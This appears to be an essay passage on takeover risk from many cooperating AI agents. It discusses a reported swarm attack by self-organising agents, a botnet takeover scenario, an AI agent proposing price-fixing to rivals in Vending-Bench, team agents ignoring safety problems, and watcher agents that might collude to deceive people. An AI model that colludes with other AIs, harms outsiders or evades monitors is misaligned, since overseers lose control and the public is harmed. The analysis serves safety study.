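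In *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack*, Leech and Fraser (2026) regard the incident as the most severe case of misalignment so far, and describe a society with its own dialect and a merit-based hierarchy. One of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get" (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Planned Obsolescence). Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

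The incident is strong evidence that agents can organise themselves quickly when nobody intends them to. Over 50 were using the board within a few hours of its first message. This weakens any plan that relies on keeping AIs apart, or on hundreds of them being too disorganised to do harm together. The incident is weaker evidence about what such a group would do with lasting power, because the agents wanted a passing score and their activity died down after many of their runs ended. Even Amodei's botnet would be a disaster rather than a takeover if people could eventually remove it and still made the important decisions afterwards.

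Rivalry doesn't reliably stop AIs from cooperating either. In February 2026 the testing company Andon Labs described a version of Vending-Bench, a business simulation, in which AI agents ran competing vending machines. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed that the competitors coordinate their prices, and they did. The result shows that AIs with opposed interests can make a deal that benefits them at the expense of outsiders, in this case the customers. It doesn't reveal a hidden goal, because Claude's instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and price-fixing is a well-known way for competitors to make more money. Agreeing on a price is also much easier than agreeing on how to divide the world, because each seller can see at once whether the others have kept to it.

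A team of AIs can act less safely than a single agent even when it has no plan to harm anyone. *Aligning AI Teams*, a November 2026 study by Srinivasan and colleagues, investigated why by giving software and consulting tasks to single agents and to teams. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, as when each bystander at an accident assumes that somebody else has called an ambulance. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Letting them talk in a group or criticise one another's work did not reliably help, but putting one agent in charge of safety did, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification.

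*Worse Together*, by Paliskara and colleagues, simulated four settings where users shared a resource and found that the group did worse when every user had their own agent than when one agent served them all. An agent fishing for one client has a reason to take as much as it can before the others do, but one that fishes for the whole village has a reason to leave some fish in the sea.

This counts against the idea that many AIs are automatically safer, but only for AIs that do what their users want. A single agent that served everyone would be the best arrangement if it were aligned and the worst if it were a paperclip maximiser. *Aligning AI Teams* is more directly relevant to takeover, because one of the main hopes for a world of many AIs is that some will notice and report what others are doing. Its results suggest that companies can't rely on this happening by itself, and should assign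 particular AIs to watch the others and give them a way to reach a human. Even that might fail if the AIs had agreed to deceive people, since a watcher from the same model might join them.
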